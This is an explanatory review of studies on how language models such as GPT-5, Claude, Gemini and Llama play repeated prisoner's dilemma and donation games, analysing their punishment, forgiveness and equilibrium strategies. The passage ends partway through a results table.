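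The scores per match are of little use for comparing the two models because they are totals, which depend on how long the matches happened to last. Steady cooperation would earn an average of about 29 points a match, but chance variation in length could easily move the average of 20 matches up or down by 5 points. Points per round would have been more informative.

To study the written reasons, Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models code a 10% sample. For each reason, the coders recorded whether the playing model mentioned how long the match might last and whether it considered what kind of opponent it faced. They agreed on 84% of the codes for match length and 87% of those for the opponent. Where they agreed, both playing models considered the opponent in about three-quarters of their reasons.

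Gemini mentioned match length more often than OpenAI's models did, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. In its summary, the shares of reasons mentioning match length are about 95% for Gemini and about 76% for OpenAI's models, while the totals from its breakdown by tournament are 70% and 58%. In the breakdown, 99% of Gemini's reasons mentioned match length at δ = 0.25, compared with 55% at δ = 0.75. The breakdown includes only ten of GPT-4o mini's reasons from the δ = 0.25 tournament, too few to show what the model was attending to.

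In one match with a 75% chance of stopping after each round, Gemini wrote that it expected four rounds, when the correct figure is 1.33, and then cooperated for the sake of the long run. Because the move was consistent with the error, Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that the written reasoning guided the choice, although a model's written reasons don't always reflect how it decides.

The models are small and old by current standards, so the results do not show what newer ones would do. Each condition also ran only once. A tournament contains hundreds of matches, but the population changes after every phase, so a chance result early can affect which opponents a model meets later. The program stopped any match after 30 rounds, which would affect about 5% of matches at δ = 0.9. The paper's description of the prompt does not mention this limit, so it probably did not change the incentives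 as presented to the models.

### Opponents that do not respond

A model that doesn't forgive a defection may be punishing its opponent or exploiting it, and against some scripted opponents the two look the same. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (journal version 2025), Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, in games announced as ten rounds long, with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. Against an opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected in every remaining round.

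This looks like grim trigger, and the result was fairly robust. Akata and colleagues changed the labels, the order of the options and the units of the payoffs, and GPT-4 and its opponent both cooperated in at most 10% of rounds in all but two versions. GPT-4 also remained unforgiving in longer games, with different cover stories and when given explicit goals.

But the opponent would have cooperated in those nine rounds whatever GPT-4 did, so defecting was also the most profitable response. GPT-4 scored 90 points, compared with 72 if it had forgiven the defection at once. When the researchers told it in advance what the opponent would do, it defected from the start, which earns 95. That is the best reply to the disclosed rule, but finding it requires no foresight because the model's moves don't affect what the opponent does later.

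GPT-4's play against an unconditional cooperator suggests that it holds grudges rather than exploits opponents. It cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points, when constant defection would have earned 100. Cooperating in the announced last round was a clear mistake for a player maximising its own points.

GPT-4 cooperated again after the single defection once it was told that other players sometimes make mistakes, although forgiving this opponent lowered its score. Akata and colleagues also had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

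An opponent that moves at random also makes it hard to tell whether a model is punishing defection or just playing for the most points. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) varied how often such an opponent cooperated. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 played much like grim trigger when the opponent cooperated less often, and more like always cooperate when it cooperated more than about 60% of the time. Llama 3 stayed close to grim trigger throughout. Permanent defection is the best reply to random moves, so Llama 3's apparent punishment would have earned it more points than forgiveness. To find out whether a model is punishing, the experimenter needs an opponent against which punishment lowers the model's score, such as one that defects once by mistake and otherwise plays tit-for-tat.

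Newer models differ widely in how they handle an announced last round. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso tested 25 models in ten cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The opponents followed scripts, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which the models had to work out.

| Model | First round | Last round |
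|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% to 100% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, which closely resembles the best reply to a conditional cooperator. Agreeableness or copying the opponent's last move would not produce this drop, but a memorised rule about last rounds could.

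Claude Opus 4.6's last-round cooperation is harder to judge. It is a mistake if the goal is to maximise its own points, but the sample prompt in the paper gives the rules and the history without stating a goal. The figures also combine results from different games and opponents, and the leading models played each combination only once, so the results show broad tendencies but not how any particular model plays against grim trigger.

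### Copies of the same model

Self-play gives a model a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on later rounds. If it believes its copy will make the same choice, it may consider only mutual cooperation, which earns it 3 points, and mutual defection, which earns it 1. Cooperation is then the better choice even in a single round.

An imperfect correlation can be enough to favor cooperation. If the two players make the same choice with probability c, a player who reasons this way expects 3c points from cooperating and c + 5(1 − c) from defecting, so cooperating is better when c is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because neither player's choice causes the other's. The threshold of 0.5 for δ assumes that a player takes the opponent's current move as given, so it does not apply to a model that reasons from correlation.

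In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos (2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models and found evidence that models do respond to correlation between their own choices and their partner's. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a copy whose choices were correlated. Models that appear to favour themselves therefore seem to do so because they expect the same behaviour, not because of the partner's identity.

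A high cooperation rate in self-play at δ = 0.9 is thus weak evidence of concern for later rounds. Games at δ = 0 would also help test for that concern. The experimenter can also compare play against a partner described as a copy with play against one described as an unrelated player, keeping δ and the payoffs the same.

Cuhel and colleagues also found that telling models to be "rational" moved different model families in opposite directions, so an experimenter should leave the word out of the prompt.

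### Partners who never meet again

Players can also punish a defector they have never met, if they learn what the defector did to others. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a donation game. In each encounter, one player decides whether to pay a cost c to give another player a larger benefit b. Players alternate between giving and receiving, and no pair meets more than once, so a recipient can never repay the donor.

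A version of grim trigger can sustain giving if players can find out about past behavior. Everyone gives only to players who have never defected. A donor who gives loses c now and receives b in the next round, while a donor who refuses keeps c but never receives anything again. If γ is the discount factor, which plays the same part as δ, a complete cycle of giving and receiving is worth −c + γb. Giving therefore pays when

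γ ≥ c/b.

If the benefit is three times the cost, for example, γ must be at least 1/3. In the experiment, recipients sent everyone a message about how the donor had behaved. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under the same condition if everyone sees these messages and the game has no known end. Without the messages, or with a known last round, self-interested players should never give.

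The experiment therefore has four versions, and cooperation can be an equilibrium in only one. The table shows how often eight models gave at γ = 0.99 in the versions without a known end. The first four are chat models, and Zhu and colleagues class the last four as focused on reasoning.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
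| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model. The models may have responded to the future benefit of a good reputation, or they may just behave better when others talk about them. Games with a known end distinguish these explanations. In those games, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, while some chat models gave often. This suggests that the reasoning models responded to whether a good reputation would benefit them later.

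Their response to the discount factor, γ, supports this. Cooperation generally rose with γ, especially among the reasoning models, some of which explicitly discussed γ when deciding. Copying a partner's last move cannot explain the result, because each partner was new. But the players had to interpret messages as well as weigh later rounds. Replacing the messages with a good-or-bad signal sharply reduced cooperation when the players had no agreed meaning for it. A model that fails in this setting may therefore understand the value of later rounds but misjudge its neighbours' reputations.

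Each result is also an average of only five runs, in which each player made about four decisions to give or refuse. Qwen3-235B's 69% has a standard error of 24 percentage points. Refusing to give is still an equilibrium when players can gossip, as always defecting is in the two-player game, so a lower rate of giving there is not in itself a mistake.

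## Reading off a model's whole strategy

When two players always cooperate, their moves don't show how either would respond to a defection. Pal and colleagues paired five language models with one another and with copies of themselves in 15 games, and told them that each game would last at least ten rounds. All five cooperated in every round. But when the researchers asked the same models what they would do after a defection, their answers amounted to five different strategies.

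### Five questions

Mapping a memory-one strategy takes five questions, one about the opening move and one about each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Economists call this way of asking for a strategy the strategy method. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) reports that the strategies people state in this game are distributed much like those researchers estimate from ordinary play. Nobody has yet shown the same for language models, and the games that Pal and colleagues ran can't be used to show it because no player defected before the final round.

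The researchers labelled the moves L and R and avoided the usual vocabulary of the prisoner's dilemma. They gave the model payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, told it that the interaction lasted "several rounds" and that its final reward was its total points, and asked for a single letter with no explanation. They asked each model each question 50 times, with settings that make answers nearly repeatable, and ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. The table shows how many of the 50 times the model cooperated. As before, the model's own move comes first in each pair.

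| Model | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift, roughly |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat, roughly |

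Most of the disagreement is in the DC and DD columns, which show what a model does after a round in which it defected. An experimenter who only looked at how these models respond to a partner's first defection would have missed it.

Dividing each count by 50 gives five probabilities, which define a strategy that can be analysed mathematically. However, a model may not follow those probabilities in a real game. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), newer models made ten choices in a row, with instructions to pick each of two actions half the time. When they could see their earlier choices, five of the models switched actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. GPT-5's 27 out of 50 comes from separate queries, so GPT-5 may not choose independently with that probability each time the situation recurs within one game.

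### Checking the answers for equilibrium

A strategy is in Nash equilibrium with a copy of itself if no other strategy scores higher against it than the copy does. There are infinitely many other strategies, but Pal and colleagues use a theorem by Levínský and colleagues to check only 32. These are the deterministic memory-one strategies, which fix a move for the first round and for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. If none of the 32 scores higher than the copy, no other strategy does either.

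At δ = 0.5, for example, GPT-4o opened with cooperation, kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, and defected after any round in which only one player had defected. After mutual defection, it returned to cooperation in 13 of 50 queries (26%).

Suppose GPT-4o's opponent defects in every round. The first defection gains 2 points. In each round of punishment, the opponent then earns 2 points less than under steady cooperation. Punishment continues only if the game does and GPT-4o does not relent, so the first such round happens with probability 0.5, the next with probability 0.5² × 0.74, the one after with probability 0.5³ × 0.74², and so on. These probabilities add up to 0.79, so the expected loss is 1.59 points. Once GPT-4o relents, the opponent faces the same choice as at the start. Defecting gains more than it loses, so the strategy is not an equilibrium.

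For any such player, who relents with probability q after each round of mutual defection, the expected number of punishment rounds is δ/(1 − δ(1 − q)). With these payoffs it must be at least 1 to deter defection, which means that

q ≤ 2 − 1/δ.

Grim trigger has q = 0 and passes whenever δ is at least 0.5. Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift have q = 1 and fail at every δ below 1.

### Four stopping probabilities

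Pal and colleagues then added a sentence giving the chance that the interaction would end after each round. They set this chance to 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, so δ was 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. The table shows how often each model returned to cooperation after mutual defection, alongside the maximum the formula allows.

| | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.5 | In equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
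| **Most that deters defection** | 99% | 89% | 75% | 0% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Never |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 64% | Never |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 34% | 60% | 26% | Except at 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 64% | 20% | 12% | Never |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | Always |

The formula accounts for every verdict except Gemini's at the three higher values of δ. Gemini relented rarely enough there, but it did not always open with cooperation. A player in equilibrium can randomise only between moves that earn it equal amounts, and the two opening moves earn different amounts against a copy of Gemini. The test is very strict about this. In another of the experiments, GPT-5 seems to have failed only because it opened with defection once in 50 queries. Even a model that passes by cooperating in all 50 queries could have a true defection rate of up to about 7%.

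The paper gives a second set of figures for GPT-4o and Gemini that doesn't match the first. In the second set, GPT-4o's rates after mutual defection are 82%, 26%, 54% and 56%. The verdicts in the table are the same with either set, but the mismatch makes the exact changes in GPT-4o's answers as δ falls unreliable.

Claude's failure is small in long games but becomes large as games get shorter. At δ = 0.99, an opponent who always defects against Forgiver gains about 1 point over the 300 it would earn from steady cooperation. At δ = 0.5, it gains 1.33 points over 6. Pal and colleagues also measured what share of a million random memory-one opponents would earn more against each strategy than a copy of that strategy does. For Claude, the share rises from 2% at δ = 0.99 to 22%, 50% and finally 100% at δ = 0.5, where any defection against Forgiver earns more than steady cooperation, even if the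 player then makes the mistake of cooperating during the punishment.

### Two standards that disagree

Llama did best by the equilibrium standard, since its strategy passed at every stopping probability. But it played essentially the same strategy each time, so passing is poor evidence that it weighs later rounds.

Gemini and GPT-5 changed in the direction that theory suggests. As the expected length of the game fell, Gemini's cooperative openings dropped from 49 out of 50 to 10 (or to 23, in the other set of figures). GPT-5's cooperation dropped from 43 to 9 after it had exploited the other player, and from 50 to 32 after mutual defection. Neither model reached an equilibrium. At δ = 0.5, GPT-5's change reduced the amount a constant defector could earn against it from 7.33 points to 6.97, but equilibrium required a reduction to 6.

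The choice of stopping probabilities favored Llama. The lowest δ, 0.5, is exactly the grim-trigger threshold for these payoffs, where cooperating and defecting give the same expected payoff. A player that always uses grim trigger therefore passes at all four values without any calculation, but it would have failed at δ = 0.25.

A single-round game hints at what Llama would have done. Pal and colleagues gave the models this version and told them there would be no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each defected in all 50 queries, Gemini cooperated in 8, and Llama cooperated in all 50. Llama's record of equilibrium play is therefore better explained by a fixed habit that happens to suit games of moderate length.

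Merely giving a stopping probability also changed how often the models forgave defections. Llama forgave 26% of defections when the prompt described the game as lasting "several rounds", but none when the prompt gave a stopping probability, even one of 0.01. GPT-4o became more forgiving after the same change. Neither response matches the incentives, because a stopping probability of 0.01 means an expected length of 100 rounds, which gives a player little reason to punish differently.

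A fairer score would combine the two standards. For each δ, the experimenter could calculate how many points the best reply gains against the model's strategy. The test could include values of δ on both sides of the threshold, so that no single strategy can do well at all of them.

### Raising the temptation to defect

Another set of experiments changed the payoffs and left the ending vague. The payoffs were 10 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating with a defector, 10 + x for defecting against a cooperator, and x for mutual defection, for every whole number x from 0 to 10. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when x is from 1 to 9.

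A player who defects gains x points at once and loses 10 − x points in each round of punishment. Grim trigger therefore deters defection when δ is at least x/10. A one-round punishment deters it only when δ is at least x/(10 − x), which is impossible when x is above 5. In an endless game, a player who relents with probability q after each round of mutual defection punishes for 1/q rounds on average, which deters defection only if q is at most (10 − x)/x.

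| x | Grim trigger needs δ of | One-round punishment needs δ of | Highest q in an endless game | GPT-5's q | GPT-4o's q | Claude's q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 100% | 94% | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 100% | 72% | 10% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.6 | Impossible | 67% | 48% | 2% | 100% |
| 7 | 0.7 | Impossible | 43% | 44% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 0.8 | Impossible | 25% | 38% | 2% | 100% |
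| 9 | 0.9 | Impossible | 11% | 48% | 0% | 100% |

Claude used Forgiver from x = 0 to x = 9. Pal and colleagues find that in an endless game, Forgiver stops being an equilibrium after x = 5, matching the predicted thresholds. GPT-5 did better here than in the stopping-probability experiments. It became less forgiving as the temptation grew, so its strategy remained an equilibrium up to x = 6 and narrowly missed being one at x = 7. GPT-4o shifted from win-stay, lose-shift at the lowest values of x to something close to grim trigger, which is an equilibrium for most of the range.

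Gemini became harsher too, and its cooperative openings fell from 46 at x = 1 to 5 at x = 9. Llama's answers showed no consistent trend. After being exploited, it cooperated 43 times out of 50 at x = 1, 13 times at x = 2 and 30 times at x = 3, an order that no account of incentives would explain.

Because the prompt didn't state δ, we cannot tell from these experiments whether a model chose well for the game it assumed it was playing. They do show that GPT-5 and Gemini respond to how much payoff a player gives up by cooperating.

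Claude's strategy responded little to the numbers, but this did not hurt its tournament results. The researchers computed tournaments between the five models' strategies in the 15 experiments without cooperative or competitive instructions, and Claude came first in 12. Almost all of these strategies cooperate with one another, so Forgiver rarely met an opponent that exploited its leniency. In the basic experiment, Claude and GPT-5 finished 0.0001 points apart.

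### What one round of memory misses

A player shown only the last round cannot count rounds of punishment or notice that an opponent defects every other time. Pal and colleagues therefore repeated the basic experiment with the last two rounds in the prompt, which raises the number of questions to 21 and the number of strategies to check from 32 to more than two million.

GPT-4o follows a memory-one version of grim trigger, which cooperates after any round of mutual cooperation, whatever happened earlier. Full grim trigger would still defect if someone had defected two rounds ago and both players had cooperated since. In that situation, GPT-4o cooperated in 43 of 50 queries when it had been the victim of the defection, and in all 50 when it had been the offender or both had defected. In a game without mistakes, the two versions produce the same play, because a player following either one never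 returns to mutual cooperation after a defection.

Claude's answers changed when the prompt included earlier rounds. When the prompt showed only one round, in which Claude had exploited the other player, it cooperated 50 times out of 50. It defected every time when mutual cooperation came before that round. It went back to cooperating only if the other player had exploited it first, which made its own defection look like retaliation. The label Forgiver therefore describes Claude's replies to a one-round prompt, which may be a poor guide to its play in a longer game.

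Llama became so lenient that it was easy to exploit. When both players had cooperated and the opponent then defected, Llama still cooperated in 38 of 50 queries. Based on these answers, an opponent who defected every second round would average about 3.7 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. In this version, tested with practically endless games, Llama and Gemini were not in equilibrium, but the other three models were.

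### Ten rounds with a known end

The 15 games described at the start had a matching set in which the prompt said that the interaction would last exactly ten rounds and listed all earlier moves. In every game it played, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. The other four models cooperated in all ten rounds.

GPT-5's play is the best reply to each of those four. It earned 32 points against each, and they earned 27. Against its own copy it earned 28, and would have earned more by defecting one round sooner. Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the models reasons backward from the end. This may be too harsh on GPT-5, since a player has reason to defect in round nine only if it expects its opponent to defect in round ten.

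The failures of Claude and GPT-4o are more informative because both models always defected in the single-round game, which poses the same problem as a known last round. They evidently could find the right answer but did not apply it after nine rounds of cooperation. A habit of continuing an established pattern could explain this, as could reluctance to betray a partner. But each pairing played only one game of each kind.

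### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues also added one sentence to the basic prompt. With "Try to get more points than the other agent", four models defected almost always, which is the right strategy when the goal is to outscore the other player, while Llama still played grim trigger. With "Be a saint", every model except Llama cooperated unconditionally.

Adding "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt stopped Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini from ever opening with cooperation, even though the basic prompt already said that the reward was the total number of points. Without the sentence, Claude and GPT-4o had opened with cooperation every time and Gemini had done so 41 times. GPT-5 and Llama always opened with cooperation, with or without it. The three defecting models may have taken the sentence as a request to be selfish rather than as a goal to plan for. Two copies that both defected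 would earn 1 point a round instead of 3. This is awkward for experimenters, who have to state a goal before they can call any move a mistake, because the wording of that goal can change a model's strategy more than the whole range of stopping probabilities did.

These results also show a weakness of the equilibrium standard, which a strategy can meet by always defecting. Mostly for this reason, 19 of the 20 strategies under the four competitive sentences were equilibria in the endless game. Under "Be a saint", four of the five strategies failed the standard completely.

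### Estimating strategies from ordinary play

Researchers who only have records of games can work backward from the moves. The usual method, strategy frequency estimation, starts from a list of candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them but makes the wrong move with some small probability γ. If a strategy correctly predicts m of a player's n moves, the probability of that player's record under the strategy is

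(1 − γ)ᵐ γⁿ⁻ᵐ.

Suppose an opponent defects only in the third of six rounds, and the player's moves are C C C D D D. The table compares each of the player's moves with the move each strategy would have made, given both players' earlier moves, and uses γ = 0.05.

| Strategy | Predicted moves | Correct | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | C C C D D D | 6 | 0.735 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C C C D D D | 6 | 0.735 |
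| Tit-for-tat | C C C D C C | 4 | 0.002 |
| Forgiver | C C C D C C | 4 | 0.002 |
| Always cooperate | C C C C C C | 3 | 0.0001 |
| Always defect | D D D D D D | 3 | 0.0001 |

With many players, the method weights these probabilities by the share of players assumed to use each strategy. It then searches for the shares and the value of γ that make the full set of records most likely. The calculation can rule out tit-for-tat here, but it cannot distinguish grim trigger from win-stay, lose-shift, because the record contains no round of mutual defection.

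*Playing Against the Machine* applied the method to GPT-5.2, which played seven games against each of 180 people at δ = 0.8. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0.

| Strategy attributed to GPT-5.2 | No chat | Chat before each game | Chat before each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 90% | 47% | 64% |
| Grim trigger | 8% | 43% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0% | 0% | 12% |

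With chat before the game, estimates of GPT-5.2's strategy shifted toward grim trigger because people gave the model different histories to respond to. The study warns against concluding that chat turned it into a grim-trigger player. Only rounds that follow a defection can distinguish the candidate strategies, and chat made defection so rare that just 16% of rounds qualified, compared with 47% without chat. In every condition, the model opened with cooperation in about nine games out of ten or more and hardly ever defected first.

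Shares also mean something different for a model than for people. A 43% share for grim trigger among people suggests that some participants use it and others don't. Every copy of GPT-5.2 is the same model, so the share can only describe how much of its play fits grim trigger.

Random errors can supply the missing defections. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small model, play 30-round games in which a program reversed 10% of their moves, so an error occurred about once every five rounds. The researchers counted how often each of a set of known strategies, given the same history, would have chosen the move the model intended. Without messages, a model told only to maximise its payoff most resembled harsh versions of tit-for-tat, and it returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9% of the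 time. When the players could exchange messages, it most resembled forgiving versions and returned to cooperation 22% of the time.

Recording the intended move matters because the reversed moves would otherwise count against whichever strategy the model was following. But the best match in a large library may fit only slightly better than the next one, so the 9% and 22% figures are more reliable than the names of the strategies.

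### Trained classifiers

Huynh, Duy-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, trained a neural network to identify the strategy that produced a record of play. They simulated 10,000 ten-round records of four strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift) against a random opponent, some with 5% errors. The network identified the strategy correctly in 98% of simulated test records.

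They then applied it to 1,800 games between copies of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large in five languages. The prompt expressed the payoffs as penalties to minimise, and the experimenters multiplied them by 0.1, 1 or 10. Of the 3,600 records, 2,914 received a label with more than 90% confidence.

| Strategy | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Mistral Large | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 29.7% | 33.7% | 23.7% |
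| Always defect | 19.4% | 25.2% | 31.7% |
| Tit-for-tat | 25.1% | 16.4% | 22.8% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 25.8% | 24.8% | 21.9% |

Higher stakes led to more cooperation. The share of GPT-4o's records labeled always defect fell from about 49% at the lowest stakes to 21% at the highest, while Mistral Large barely changed. Language also affected the labels, with always cooperate and always defect together making up about 60% in Arabic and Chinese and about half in English, French and Vietnamese.

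Multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change the incentives. Huynh and colleagues describe the models' change with stakes as sensitivity to incentives, but the size of the numbers seems to influence the models in some other way. The paper contrasts this change with an evolutionary simulation in which higher stakes lead to almost universal defection. The simulated players defect more because larger payoff differences make them copy successful neighbours more reliably, so the result is weak evidence about what a self-interested player should do.

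The labels should also be treated with caution. The prompts gave equal numbers of players cooperative and selfish personalities, which probably accounts for part of the split between always cooperate and always defect. Grim trigger was not among the four options, so the network had to label any grim-trigger play as another strategy, such as win-stay, lose-shift if the opponent went back to cooperating. About a quarter of the confidently classified records fitted more than one strategy, and if a game never called for punishment, the classifier can't determine whether the player would have punished.

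### Newer models

No published study appears to have put the five questions to the leading models of late 2026. Most of the evidence on models newer than GPT-5 comes from ordinary play. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 against generous partners and against extortionate ones, which cooperate only enough to come out ahead. The models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones, so all three clearly responded to how their partner played.

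In the last round they generally defected against extortionate partners. Against generous ones, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, the same split that Pal and colleagues found between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The difference between the two companies' models has therefore persisted across at least one generation. Last-round play doesn't show how either model would punish a defection at δ = 0.9 or 0.5. Asking the models would take only 250 short queries for each combination of model and stopping probability.

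## Prompting a model to plan over the rest of the game

A model may be able to compare future payoffs but do so only when prompted. Researchers can test for this ability by telling the model what to work out before it moves. In predict-then-act prompting, the model predicts the opponent's next move, then chooses its own. In posterior-sampling best response, the model names a strategy the opponent may be using, and a program finds the plan with the highest payoff against that strategy over the rest of the game.

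### Predicting only the next move

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* introduced predict-then-act prompting under the name "social chain-of-thought". In each round, the model first predicts which option the other player will choose. A second query repeats that prediction and prompts the model to imagine the result of each of its own options, then choose one.

The method helped GPT-4 in a coordination game called the Battle of the Sexes. Two players score only when they pick the same option, and each has a different favourite, worth 10 points to that player and 7 to the other. GPT-4 did badly against an opponent that alternated between the options. It could predict the alternation from round five onwards, but it kept choosing its own favourite. When it had to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate too.

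Predicting the opponent's move helps in that game because the best reply depends on the prediction, whereas in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma defecting is always better. With the usual payoffs, a player who thinks the opponent will cooperate with probability p can expect 3p points from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 + p points.

A player who maximises only the current round's payoff therefore defects whatever it predicts the other player will do. Raising δ does not change this, because δ does not affect the current round's payoff.

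GPT-4 did not follow this logic strictly. Akata and colleagues had 195 people play ten announced rounds against it, some with the extra prediction step and some without. Both players cooperated slightly more often when GPT-4 predicted first, although people's scores did not measurably change. A strict one-round maximiser would have defected every time, making mutual cooperation impossible.

This doesn't mean that GPT-4 was looking ahead. In further experiments, it did not adjust its play in the last round or when the researchers varied the continuation probability.

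### Simulating the rest of the game

Kang's procedure, posterior-sampling best response, replaces the prediction of one move with a guess about the opponent's whole strategy. "Posterior" refers to the probabilities a player assigns after seeing the evidence. Each round has three steps:

1. The model reads the rules, the record of play and a list of strategies with short descriptions. It weighs how well each strategy fits the record and names one, drawn in proportion to those weights.
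2. A program simulates the rest of the game for every plan on the list, with the opponent following the strategy that the model named.
3. The program plays the next move of the plan with the highest average total. The procedure starts again in the following round.

Kang's prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and −5, which give a grim-trigger threshold of 0.4. The cooperative strategy in the experiment is to punish a defection by defecting for three rounds, then return to cooperation. The table shows the expected totals for two plans at δ = 0.75 under different actions by the opponent.

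| Plan | Three-round punishment | Grim trigger | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the three-round rule | 12 | 12 | 12 | −7.31 |
| Always defect | 7.31 | 5 | 20 | 0 |

The program cooperates if the model names the three-round rule or grim trigger, and defects if it names either of the other two strategies. A correct guess about the opponent's strategy can therefore lead to cooperation, whereas a player that maximises only its payoff in the current round always defects, even when it correctly guesses the opponent's next move.

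However, acting on a single draw can lead a player to defect when cooperating has the higher expected payoff. Suppose a player thinks there is a 90% chance that the opponent plays grim trigger and a 10% chance that it always cooperates. Defecting throughout is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5 points on average, and cooperating is worth 12, so a player who weighed both possibilities would cooperate. A player using the sampling procedure draws the unconditional cooperator in about one round in ten, and then defects. With two such players, the first defection would come after about five rounds on average.

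Kang proves that if average payoffs run from 0 to 1, this loss is at most the probability that two independent draws would give different strategies. That probability is 18% in this example, and it would be about 2% if the player were 99% sure of one strategy.

### What the convergence results assume

Kang proves that both kinds of reasoning eventually lead to equilibrium play, but each leads to an equilibrium of a different game. The proofs build on a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about players who update their beliefs and reply optimally to them. Each player's initial beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that the player does not rule out anything that can actually happen.

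Players who predict the next move and give the best reply for that round eventually reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, provided their predictions become accurate along the path the game actually takes. If they respond only to the most likely move, as in predict-then-act prompting, the proof also requires that no player randomises. The result is almost trivial in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is the only single-round equilibrium and players who maximise each round's payoff reach it immediately, without learning anything.

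Players who plan over the rest of the game eventually play much as they would in some Nash equilibrium of that remaining game. This does not imply cooperation, because constant defection is one of those equilibria. The assumptions are also more demanding:

- The opponent's true strategy must be on the player's list, and the list must be finite.
- The record must eventually rule out any listed strategy that would change the value of some plan.
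- The players must actually carry out the plans they select.

The record of a cooperative game cannot normally meet the second condition. A hundred rounds of mutual cooperation would not change the relative probabilities of grim trigger and unconditional cooperation, although the best plan against each is different.

Kang avoids the problem by leaving unconditional cooperation off the proof's list of strategies. The list contains grim trigger, constant defection and six fixed cycles, such as two rounds of cooperation followed by one of defection. Every strategy except grim trigger defects at least once in its first four rounds. If the opponent cooperates in all four, only grim trigger remains, and the player concludes that a defection would bring permanent punishment, although it has never seen a defection.

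So the player's confidence in the threat comes from the list. A proof can assume such a list, but a player with a more realistic one would have to defect to find out whether its opponent punishes. Kang notes that the list in the experiments could be broader and claims identification only for the short one.

Self-play adds a difficulty because the opponent is another planner, which chooses a strategy again in every round. Kang points out that even a learning opponent follows one fixed rule, since its method of learning does not change, but that more complicated rule would also have to be on the list. Kang's check covers an opponent that actually follows the listed cooperative strategy, so it applies to two planners only if they keep selecting that strategy.

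### Qwen 3.5-27B against itself

In Kang's experiments, two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played each of the five games 20 times under each procedure. Every game lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75 after each round. Kang included a baseline in which the model chose its move directly.

In one experiment, Kang counted a round as a success if the players' moves matched either an equilibrium of the single round or the cooperative path of the repeated game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both mutual defection and mutual cooperation counted. In a second experiment, the prompt included the cooperative strategy and an instruction to expect the opponent to follow it, and only mutual cooperation counted. In a third, the players were not given the payoffs and had to learn them from noisy private rewards.

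The table gives the success rates in the prisoner's dilemma over rounds 190 to 200.

| | Direct choice | Predict-then-act | Simulated planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, payoffs known | 100% | 100% | 100% |
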